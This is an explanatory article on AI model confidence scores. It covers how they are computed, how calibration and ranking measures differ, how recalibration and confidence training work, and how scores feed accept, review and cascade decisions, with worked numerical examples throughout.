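# Model confidence scores: do they explain failures, or only route and triage them?

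## What is a confidence score, and what would it take to explain a failure?

A confidence score is a number that accompanies a model's answer and indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. Language models, image classifiers and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can all produce one. Developers use the scores to decide which answers to accept, which to pass to a stronger model and which to send to a person. Some people also use a score to explain an error, as in "it got this wrong because it was unsure", but an explanation requires more than an estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct.

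*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) uses a made-up example to show that a confident wrong answer can have different causes. In a street photograph, a traffic cone stands to the right of a parked car. A user asks a vision-language model whether the cone is to the left of the car, and the model answers yes with high confidence. The cone may be small, blurred or partly covered, so that the picture offered little to go on. The model may have answered from the question alone, in which case it would still answer yes if given a blank canvas instead of the photograph. Or it may have identified both objects but reversed the relation between them. The confidence score could be 0.90 in any of these cases, yet a sharper photograph would help with the blurred cone and probably do nothing for the reversed relation.

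### Where the number comes from

Classifiers give the simplest score. A classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each label it could assign, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one. The confidence score is the largest of them:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cone", "bollard" and "bin" into a score of 0.67 for "cone". Raising the top logit from 2 to 4 increases that score to 0.94. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many confident mistakes to the steep exponential in softmax. In one of its tests, a classifier of handwritten digits returned an average top probability of 91% on random noise.

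A language model runs the same calculation at every step, over its whole vocabulary of word-pieces, or tokens. An answer of several tokens therefore comes with several probabilities, and token-probability confidence combines them. A common way is to take their geometric mean, which for an input $x$ and an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ is

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x)\right)$$

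Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The probability of that exact string is their product, 0.432. The logarithms of the three probabilities sum to −0.839 and their mean is −0.280, so the score is $e^{-0.280}$, or 0.756. Dividing by the number of tokens, $N$, keeps length alone from lowering the score. If the same three probabilities occurred twice, the product would fall to 0.187, but the score would stay at 0.756.

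This number reflects wording as well as substance. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing can have a low probability, however secure the claim is. The number also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this on five open models and four question sets, keeping each answer the same, including any mistakes, and changing only the text before it. The mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

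One way around the wording problem is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a score called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "(A)" as the score. The response they scored was a single option label, however long the original answer was.

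Stated confidence, also called verbalised or verbal confidence, is a score that the model writes out as text, so it requires no access to token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with a figure such as "61%" or a word such as "Medium". Now a prompt is usually enough, without special training. Kim and Kang, for instance, asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Stated confidence is useful in practice because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, so outside users have only the text to work with (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026).

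Anyone who can put the same question to a model repeatedly can also count how often it gives the same answer. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the answers in $K$ independent samples and $\hat{a}$ is the most frequent one, the agreement score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Four matching answers out of five give 0.8. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, also averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, and then mixed the two numbers half and half. If the four matching samples stated 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, their average is 0.90 and the mixed score is 0.85. Agreement has an obvious blind spot, which is that a model making the same mistake every time scores a perfect 1.

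The last source is a confidence probe, a small classifier that someone trains on the model's internal activations. While it processes text, a language model represents each position as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. The researcher collects hidden states for many answers already marked right or wrong and fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

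comes as close as possible to the marks. This is the form in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits a separate probe at each layer of the network. A weighted sum of 1.1 becomes a score of 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues had trained an early relative, P(IK), short for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They retrained the whole model along with the added output, though, whereas a probe leaves the model as it was.

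### What the model reports and what others measure

Stated confidence is the only one of these scores that the model itself reports. Softmax outputs, token probabilities, agreement and probes are measurements that someone else makes on the model's outputs or internals. P(True) has features of both, because the experimenter asks the model for a judgement but records the probability behind the reply, regardless of which option the model would have chosen.

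The evidence so far suggests that a model's stated confidence is not a direct readout of its token probabilities or of its internal information about accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues found that internal signals explain a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper split between accuracy and stated confidence. Linear probes could predict both from the model's activations, with $R^2$ (the share of variation a prediction captures) of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, but the two predictions used directions in activation space at right angles to each other. Such a model can contain usable information about its own accuracy and still write "95%" for reasons that have little to do with that information.

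*Not One Belief* (2026) repeats a standing caution that a probe can learn the task itself and reveal little about what the model's representation encodes. For example, if a model usually gets questions about obscure dates wrong, a probe that detects obscure dates will predict its errors quite well. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same worry about P(IK), which might pick up how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. This matters for explaining failures, because a probe that has only learned which questions tend to be answered wrongly gives information about the questions rather than the model.

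### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be well calibrated or rank answers well, and neither guarantees the other. A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right. A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are.

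| Answer | Score | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | right | |
| 2 | 0.94 | right | |
| 3 | 0.90 | wrong | reversed relation |
| 4 | 0.88 | right | |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong | blurred image |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | guess from the question |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | misread label |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score, takes the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin:

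$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins 0.2 wide, answers 1 to 5 fall in the top bin. Their mean score is 0.90 and four of the five are right, so the gap is 0.10. Answers 6 to 8 average 0.70 with two of three right, a gap of 0.033. Answers 9 and 10 average 0.50 and both are wrong, a gap of 0.50. Weighted by each bin's share of the answers (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the gaps add up to an ECE of 0.16. Lower is better, and zero means the mean score equals the success rate in every bin.

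The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answer 3, the cone-and-car mistake at 0.90, scores below only two of the right answers. Answer 7 scores below five of them, and answers 9 and 10 each score below all six. The right answer therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

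Now give all ten answers the same score of 0.60. Six of the ten are right, so ECE drops to zero, and AUROC drops to 0.5 because the score no longer tells any answer from any other. Halve the original scores instead and AUROC stays at 0.79, since the order has not changed, but ECE rises to 0.22. (Recalibration methods exploit this freedom in the other direction, by shifting the level of the scores to match success rates.)

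ECE also depends on how often the model is right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer the same score $q$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. A model that always gives a score of 1.0 therefore has an ECE of 0.4 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.1 if it is right 90% of the time, although in both cases its scores do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. So a lower ECE for a more accurate model is weak evidence that its scores are more informative.

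The same divergence appears in real systems. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave its wrong predictions a mean probability of 80%, which is useless as an estimate of how likely they were to be right. Yet its AUROC was 0.93. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its probe, which reads the hidden state where a model's written reasoning ends and its answer begins, had an ECE 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence across two model families and four benchmarks. The probe estimated the model's chances on a question well, but among several answers to the same question it only weakly ranked the correct ones above the incorrect ones.

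Neither ECE nor AUROC uses the last column of the table, which gives the causes of the four wrong answers. If those causes were shuffled among the wrong answers or deleted, ECE would still be 0.16 and AUROC would still be 0.79. A developer could bring both measures to their ideal values and learn nothing about why the remaining errors occur.

### Five claims a score might support

People attach at least five different claims to a confidence score, and each needs its own evidence.

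| Claim | Kind | In the cone-and-car case |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is probably wrong | Detection | "Yes" is unlikely to be right |
| This case should be handled differently | Routing | Send the photograph to a person |
| The error is of this type | Diagnosis | It is a spatial error |
| The error arose at this step | Diagnosis | The model located both objects and then compared them wrongly |
| This is what caused it | Diagnosis | With a sharper image the answer would have been "no" |

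AUROC and ECE are evidence about detection. Routing means using a score to choose the model, prompt or procedure that handles a case, and judging it requires evidence that the alternative does better on the cases it receives. The score need not be a probability. In *Confidence as Control*, a survey of how systems use these signals, Li, Zhou and colleagues count any signal as confidence if it bears on reliability and affects a later decision, from token probabilities to the verdict of a separate judging model. Sending a doubtful case to a competent person can work well even when nobody knows why it is doubtful. This is a large part of the practical appeal of confidence scores, but it also means that successful routing is not evidence of diagnosis.

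To choose well between remedies, though, a system needs to know more about a failure than that the answer is probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues consider several remedies for a case like the cone and the car: enhance the image and direct the model back to the objects, instruct it to check the picture instead of relying on what sounds plausible, or have it check the relation explicitly.

Identifying an error's type, location or cause does not necessarily reveal the other two. "Spatial error" correctly labels the cone-and-car mistake whether the cone was blurred, the model didn't use the photograph or it reversed the relation, so a tool could name the type every time without ever finding a cause. Locating the step where an error appears may not reveal the cause either. In a long chain of reasoning, the first false statement may be on line six, while its cause is a figure that the model misread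 on line two or a page that a search tool failed to return. Someone can also know the cause without knowing the location, as when a sharper photograph fixes the answer but nobody can tell which stage of processing the blur had affected.

### A working definition of explanation

For practical purposes, an explanation of a failure is information about what change would have prevented it. Unlike a merely plausible story, such an explanation can be tested by making the change. One test is to sharpen the photograph, keep the question the same, and see whether the model's "yes" becomes "no". Another is to replace the photograph with a blank canvas and see whether the model still answers "yes". A third is to ask whether the cone is to the *right* of the car and see whether the model answers "yes" to that as well. The blank canvas and the reworded question don't repair anything, but they help narrow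 down which repair to try. Prakash and colleagues treat an answer that stays the same with the blank canvas as consistent with a guess from the question, and they describe their probes as behavioural tests, not causal explanations of what happens inside the model.

Asking people to judge the cause by inspection is an unreliable substitute. In the same study, three annotators examined 200 examples and chose among labels such as insufficient visual evidence, reliance on the question's wording, and a mismatch between image and text. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.236, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If annotators disagree this much about the cause, a score's match with one annotator's labels is weak evidence that it explains the failure.

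The definition is loose in that most failures could have been prevented in several ways, some of them uninformative. For example, the cone error would not have happened with a better model, or if the user had never asked. Useful information identifies a change that would prevent this error but not errors with other causes.

Changing a confidence score would seldom have prevented a failure, because a model normally states the score after it has answered. Kumaran and colleagues gave a model an answer it had already produced, then altered its internal activations to raise or lower its stated confidence while the answer stayed the same. Their results help explain where the score comes from, but not why an answer was wrong.

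A score could still indicate the cause of a failure without being the cause, as a thermometer reading can indicate an infection. For the blurred photograph in the table, a score of 0.70 would have to appear when images are blurred but not when the model reverses a relation or guesses from the question. Prakash and colleagues argue formally that a single number is not, in general, enough to distinguish these causes, and a full test of any score would need both controlled changes to the input and a set of labelled failures. Without such evidence, 0.70 means that the answer may well be wrong, and the person who receives the case still has to find out why.

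## What does calibration fix, and what does it leave alone?

If answers scored 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, a developer can use post-hoc recalibration, which corrects the scores without changing the model. The developer can also train the model until its stated confidence is closer to its success rate, which takes more work. Recalibration changes the level of the scores but barely changes their order. Training can change the order too, so it can make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

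### Correcting the scores afterwards

All the common calibration methods start from held-out answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The developer fits a correction on those answers and applies it to the scores of new ones.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them further apart. The developer picks the $T$ that makes the correct labels of the held-out cases most probable. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "cone", "bollard" and "bin" give "cone" a score of 0.94. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 2, 0.5 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the score falls to 7.39/10.04, or 0.74. "Cone" still has the largest logit, so the answer stays the same and accuracy cannot change.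 Guo and colleagues found this method the simplest and fastest of those they compared and, to their surprise, often the most effective.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives Platt scaling as $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the raw score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the developer fits the two parameters $a$ and $b$ on the held-out answers. For a stated confidence, $z$ can be the log odds, so a stated 0.95 gives $z$ = ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If the fit gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the corrected score is $\sigma(0.97)$, or 0.73, and a stated 0.80 becomes 0.55.

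Isotonic regression assumes no formula, only that a higher score should never mean a lower success rate. It goes through the held-out answers from the lowest score to the highest and merges neighbours wherever the success rate would otherwise fall. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes the result as piecewise constant, in other words a staircase. For the ten answers scored between 0.45 and 0.96, six of them right, the staircase has four steps:

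| Original scores | Right | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.96 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.75, 0.82, 0.88, 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.65, 0.70 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |

ECE on these ten answers drops from 0.16 to zero, which is unsurprising because the method fitted the steps to the same ten answers. The score for the cone-and-car mistake falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the same score as three right answers.

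### Why the order survives

AUROC depends only on comparisons between pairs of answers. A strictly increasing correction $f$ preserves every comparison, because $f(s_i) > f(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$, so AUROC stays the same. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ is such a correction. A hospital that sends the lowest-scoring 10% of cases to a specialist would send the same cases with or without the correction.

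Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but its flat steps create ties, which AUROC usually counts as half a win. In the ten-answer example, four pairs that had been in the wrong order become ties, raising AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. The gain comes from removing orderings that happened to be wrong in the fitting data, and on new answers the same steps can remove correct ones.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the labels within one case, but it can reorder the top scores of different cases, though only if there are three or more labels. Suppose one photograph has logits of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 0 and −7. Their top scores are 0.79 and 0.73. With $T = 2$, they become 0.58 and 0.62. The first score falls further because two other labels gain substantial probability, while in the second photograph only one does.

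Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score, because it maps identical scores to identical scores. A model that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. Any threshold will either accept all of its answers or reject all of them.

A second model with the same accuracy gives half of its answers a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and 90% of the first half and 50% of the second are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.74, so a developer can use its scores to find the answers that are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), distinguishes the two models. It is 0.21 for the constant score and 0.17 for the divided one, and lower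 is better. This makes it a more sensible training target than ECE, which a model can bring to zero by always stating its average accuracy.

### Training a model to state its chances

Suppose a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2] &= p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \\ &= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

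where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is smallest when $q = p$. A penalty with this property is a proper scoring rule. Plenty of reasonable-looking penalties lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $y$, a model with a 70% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 0.7 and only 0.30 by stating 1.0, so training would push it towards overconfidence.

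Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the Brier penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model was sure or guessing. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence, and pays

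$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The first term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With both terms, a model that states its true chance of being right, $p$, has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25.

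Not every proper scoring rule keeps this balance. Logarithmic loss is proper but has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues prove that this can give a worse answer a higher expected reward. A model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model on further examples. The difficulty is that a language model doesn't output a number $q$. It assigns probabilities to the tokens "0" to "100" and writes one of them. ConfTuner therefore takes the squared error that each possible figure would incur and averages these errors, weighted by the probability $q_i$ that the model writes the figure $i$:

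$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The expected loss is a weighted average, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the figure with the smallest expected error. This is the figure closest to $p$, by the algebra above, so a model with a two-in-three chance of being right should write 67. The training needs only answers marked right or wrong, not target confidences, and 2,000 questions were enough.

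The first number in each result below is a baseline. RLCR's baseline is the same base model trained with the standard reward, and ConfTuner's is the model before fine-tuning. Both methods used HotpotQA for training, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. HotpotQA is also one of ConfTuner's five test sets.

| Method and model | Tested on | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
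| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | six other sets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | five sets | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | five sets | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | five sets | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

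The AUROC column shows that training can make confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can't do. The model trained with the standard reward stated confidences that carried no information about which answers were right, and no increasing correction could have added any. Training with RLCR produced confidences that did carry this information. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues left out the analysis at test time, ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, whereas adding the analysis to the standard model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

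The gains are uneven, though. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. ConfTuner barely changed Qwen's ECE on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.131 before, 0.130 after). On HotpotQA itself, Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 after tuning.

One of Damani and colleagues' baselines shows that a score can rank answers fairly well while being badly calibrated. They took the standard model's answers to HotpotQA and averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens. This score had an ECE of 0.36, which is poor calibration, but its AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. A developer who only wanted to rank answers to that kind of question could have skipped RLCR training, and Platt scaling might have repaired much of the calibration. On the six other datasets, RLCR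 ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against the baseline's 0.60.

More computation can also improve the ranking without training. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) made the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B write about 200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. On 126 fact-retrieval questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84, while its accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%). The sample is small, but the result fits the point that a better ranking requires new information about each answer.

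### A pre-registered failure and its rescue

A model's repeated attempts at a question are one source of information about its accuracy. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train a small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, to state this information directly. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A linear probe on its last layer reached 0.805, so the model's activations held far more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence did.

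Cacioli published the design and the rules for judging success before collecting the evaluation data. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers, checked against an answer key, set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the agreement score counts matching answers whether or not they are right. As planned, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers.

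The planned experiment failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 on 1,000 new questions, accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model gave near-maximum confidence even more often than before. Under the rules fixed in advance, the project was supposed to stop. Cacioli blames the filter. The model had been wrong all ten times on 729 of the 2,000 questions, and these examples should have taught it when to state 5%. The filter removed them, along with other low targets, and left a training set in which nearly every target was 95%.

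Cacioli then removed the filter and retrained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC reached 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled among them, stayed at 0.501, so the model trained on the real targets had learned more than the format. But it used almost only two values instead of a graded scale, stating 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test answers and 95% for 498. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. Cacioli did not compute ECE, but the stated confidence was off by about 17 or 18 percentage points in both groups. A developer could correct this by reading 5% as 22% and 95% as 77%, without changing AUROC.

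Cacioli designed the second experiment after seeing the first one fail, so it is exploratory, and it covers one small model and one training run. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence, and the errors in the new answers may simply be easier to spot. Still, a practical lesson from the first experiment's failure is to check that the data used to train stated confidence contains enough wrong answers.

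### The same answers under another protocol

All these figures also depend on how researchers measure the scores. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence the same, but varied the text before the answer, the way they combined token probabilities, the rule for marking answers correct and the method of estimating ECE. They did this in 20 settings, one for each pairing of a model with a question set.

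The text before the answer mattered most. When this was only the bare question, the AUROC of token-probability confidence averaged 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. Using the prompt that had originally produced the answer raised the AUROC in all 20 settings, to an average of 0.757, which was higher than that of stated confidence. In 8 of the settings, the better measure changed by a margin that sampling error could not explain. A researcher could therefore use the same answers to report that either stated confidence or token probability is the better measure, depending on the text placed before the answer.

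Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction in the prompt. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.549 to 0.722, even though neither prompt asked the model for its confidence.

ECE was also misleading because it doesn't show the direction of errors. The token score's average ECE was almost the same in the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308), but the score was below the model's accuracy in 18 settings after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. For the same reason, a stricter marking rule could change the comparison between token and stated scores. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered accuracy, which brought it closer to the low token scores and further from the high stated ones. This moved the ECE gap between them by 0.181 in the bare context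 but only 0.005 in the original one. The choice of ECE estimator mattered much less, at 0.027 or below.

The most important result for recalibration is that the corrections did not transfer between contexts. Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression in one context and applied them to the same answers in the other. The Brier score got worse in every setting, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average. Corrections fitted in the right context gave Brier scores of 0.17 to 0.20. A developer who edits the prompt of a deployed system may therefore need to recalibrate even though the model hasn't changed. The evidence comes mostly from short answers by models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a multiple-choice format, the effect on ECE was small for four of the five models.

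### A rate for a group

A calibrated score is a success rate for a group of answers measured under the same conditions. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to each of its answers to 1,000 questions about street photographs, and 700 of them are right. It might have answered 160 of 400 questions about blurred photographs correctly (40%) and 540 of 600 about sharp ones (90%). The score is then perfectly calibrated for the whole group, although it overstates the model's accuracy on blurred photographs and understates it on sharp ones.

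The developer could calibrate the two parts separately and report 0.4 and 0.9. These scores would be more useful because they show where the errors concentrate. But they would still only be success rates, and the 240 wrong answers about blurred photographs could still have any of the causes in the cone-and-car example. Training separate scores for what the model saw and how it reasoned would divide the cases more finely but would not by itself establish a cause either.

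Proper scoring rules have the same limit, because the best confidence to state depends only on $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. If a blurred cone and a tendency to reverse left and right each leave the model with a 70% chance of being correct, it gets the best expected Brier score by stating 0.7 in both cases. Stating different confidences would not improve that score, even if the model could tell the two cases apart.

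## How does a score become a decision to accept, escalate or review?

Suppose a calibrated score gives an answer a 70% chance of being right. Whether to accept it depends on how serious a mistake would be and on the drawbacks of each alternative: escalating the case to a larger model, sending it to a person (triage) or withholding the answer (abstention).

### A threshold from two costs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify a case. Suppose a wrong answer costs $e$, a review costs $r$, and the reviewer is always right. Accepting an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right costs $e(1-p)$ on average, so accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

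$$e(1-p) < r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

With an error cost of $e = 10$ and a review cost of $r = 1$, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected error cost of 0.5, so the system should accept it. At 70%, the expected error cost is 3, so the system should send the answer to review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and it rises to 0.99 if an error costs 100 times as much as a review.

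The rule only needs each score to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if answers scored 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, accepting one costs 2.5 on average instead of 0.5, when a review would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

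Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, a review costs $r + e(1-q)$, and the system should accept when

$$p > q - \frac{r}{e}$$

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.85. An answer with an 87% chance of being right is now accepted, because the expected loss is 1.3 from accepting it and 1.5 from reviewing it.

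The reviewer's accuracy can also vary from case to case, and then a low score may be a poor reason to ask for a review. Suppose an error costs 10 and a review costs 1. On a blurred photograph, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the reviewer, who sees the same blur, has a 60% chance, so a review reduces the expected cost of errors by 0.5. On a sharp photograph, the model might have an 80% chance and the reviewer 99%, so a review reduces it by 1.9. Only the sharp photograph should go to the reviewer, even though the blurred one has the lower score.

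### Cascades

The same reasoning applies to model cascades. A small model answers every question, and a deferral rule passes some of them, usually those with scores below a threshold, to a larger model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule defers exactly when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. This is the same rule as for the fallible reviewer, where that fraction is $r/e$.

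The small model's confidence is enough to decide when to escalate if it ranks questions in the same order as the difference in reliability between the two models. This holds when the large model is equally reliable on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe cases where confidence fails, such as when the large model is a specialist that does worse than the small one outside its field, or when the labels are so noisy that neither model can beat chance. In both cases the small model's confidence is low, but escalating gains nothing. A shift between training and deployment data can also make the confidence unreliable.

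Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, give each question a gain of +1 if the large model corrects the small one, −1 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. For 100 questions, the outcomes might be:

| Small model | Large model | Questions | Gain per escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 66 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 4 | −1 |
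| wrong | right | 12 | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | 18 | 0 |

The small model is right on 70 of the 100 questions and the large one on 78. Suppose the budget allows only 12 escalations. A score that ranks all 30 of the small model's errors below all 70 of its right answers has a perfect AUROC of 1. Escalating the 12 lowest-scoring questions leaves accuracy at 70% if both models get them wrong, but raises it to 82% if they are the 12 errors that the large model can correct. AUROC for errors is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict the result. Hossen and colleagues therefore measured how well low confidence identifies the correctable errors, and on one test of knowledge and reasoning the result was close to chance.

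Running both models on every question would reveal the gain, but it would defeat the purpose of the cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small additional model to predict the difference in correctness or the large model's confidence, using examples that both models have already processed. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combines a similar prediction with signals from the small model's internal states. This combination reduced deferrals by up to 42.5% compared with using the top probability. Other systems choose a model before any has answered. Li and colleagues describe one that uses the question to predict the gap in quality between a small and a large model, then checks that gap against the quality the user requires.

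### What an intervention fixes and what it breaks

Escalation can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones, and so can a second prompt or a human review. Prakash and colleagues put both effects into an accounting identity. If accuracy was $a$ before the intervention, then

$$\text{new accuracy} = a + (1-a) \times \text{fix rate} - a \times \text{break rate}$$

where the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the intervention corrects and the break rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Escalating all 100 questions in the table fixes 12 of 30 errors (40%) and breaks 4 of 70 right answers (5.7%), which gives 0.70 + 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.78.

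When accuracy $a$ is above 0.5, there are more right answers to break than wrong answers to fix. At an accuracy of 90%, each percentage point of fix rate adds 0.1 points of accuracy, while each point of break rate removes 0.9. The intervention raises accuracy only if its fix rate is more than nine times its break rate, or in general more than $a/(1-a)$ times.

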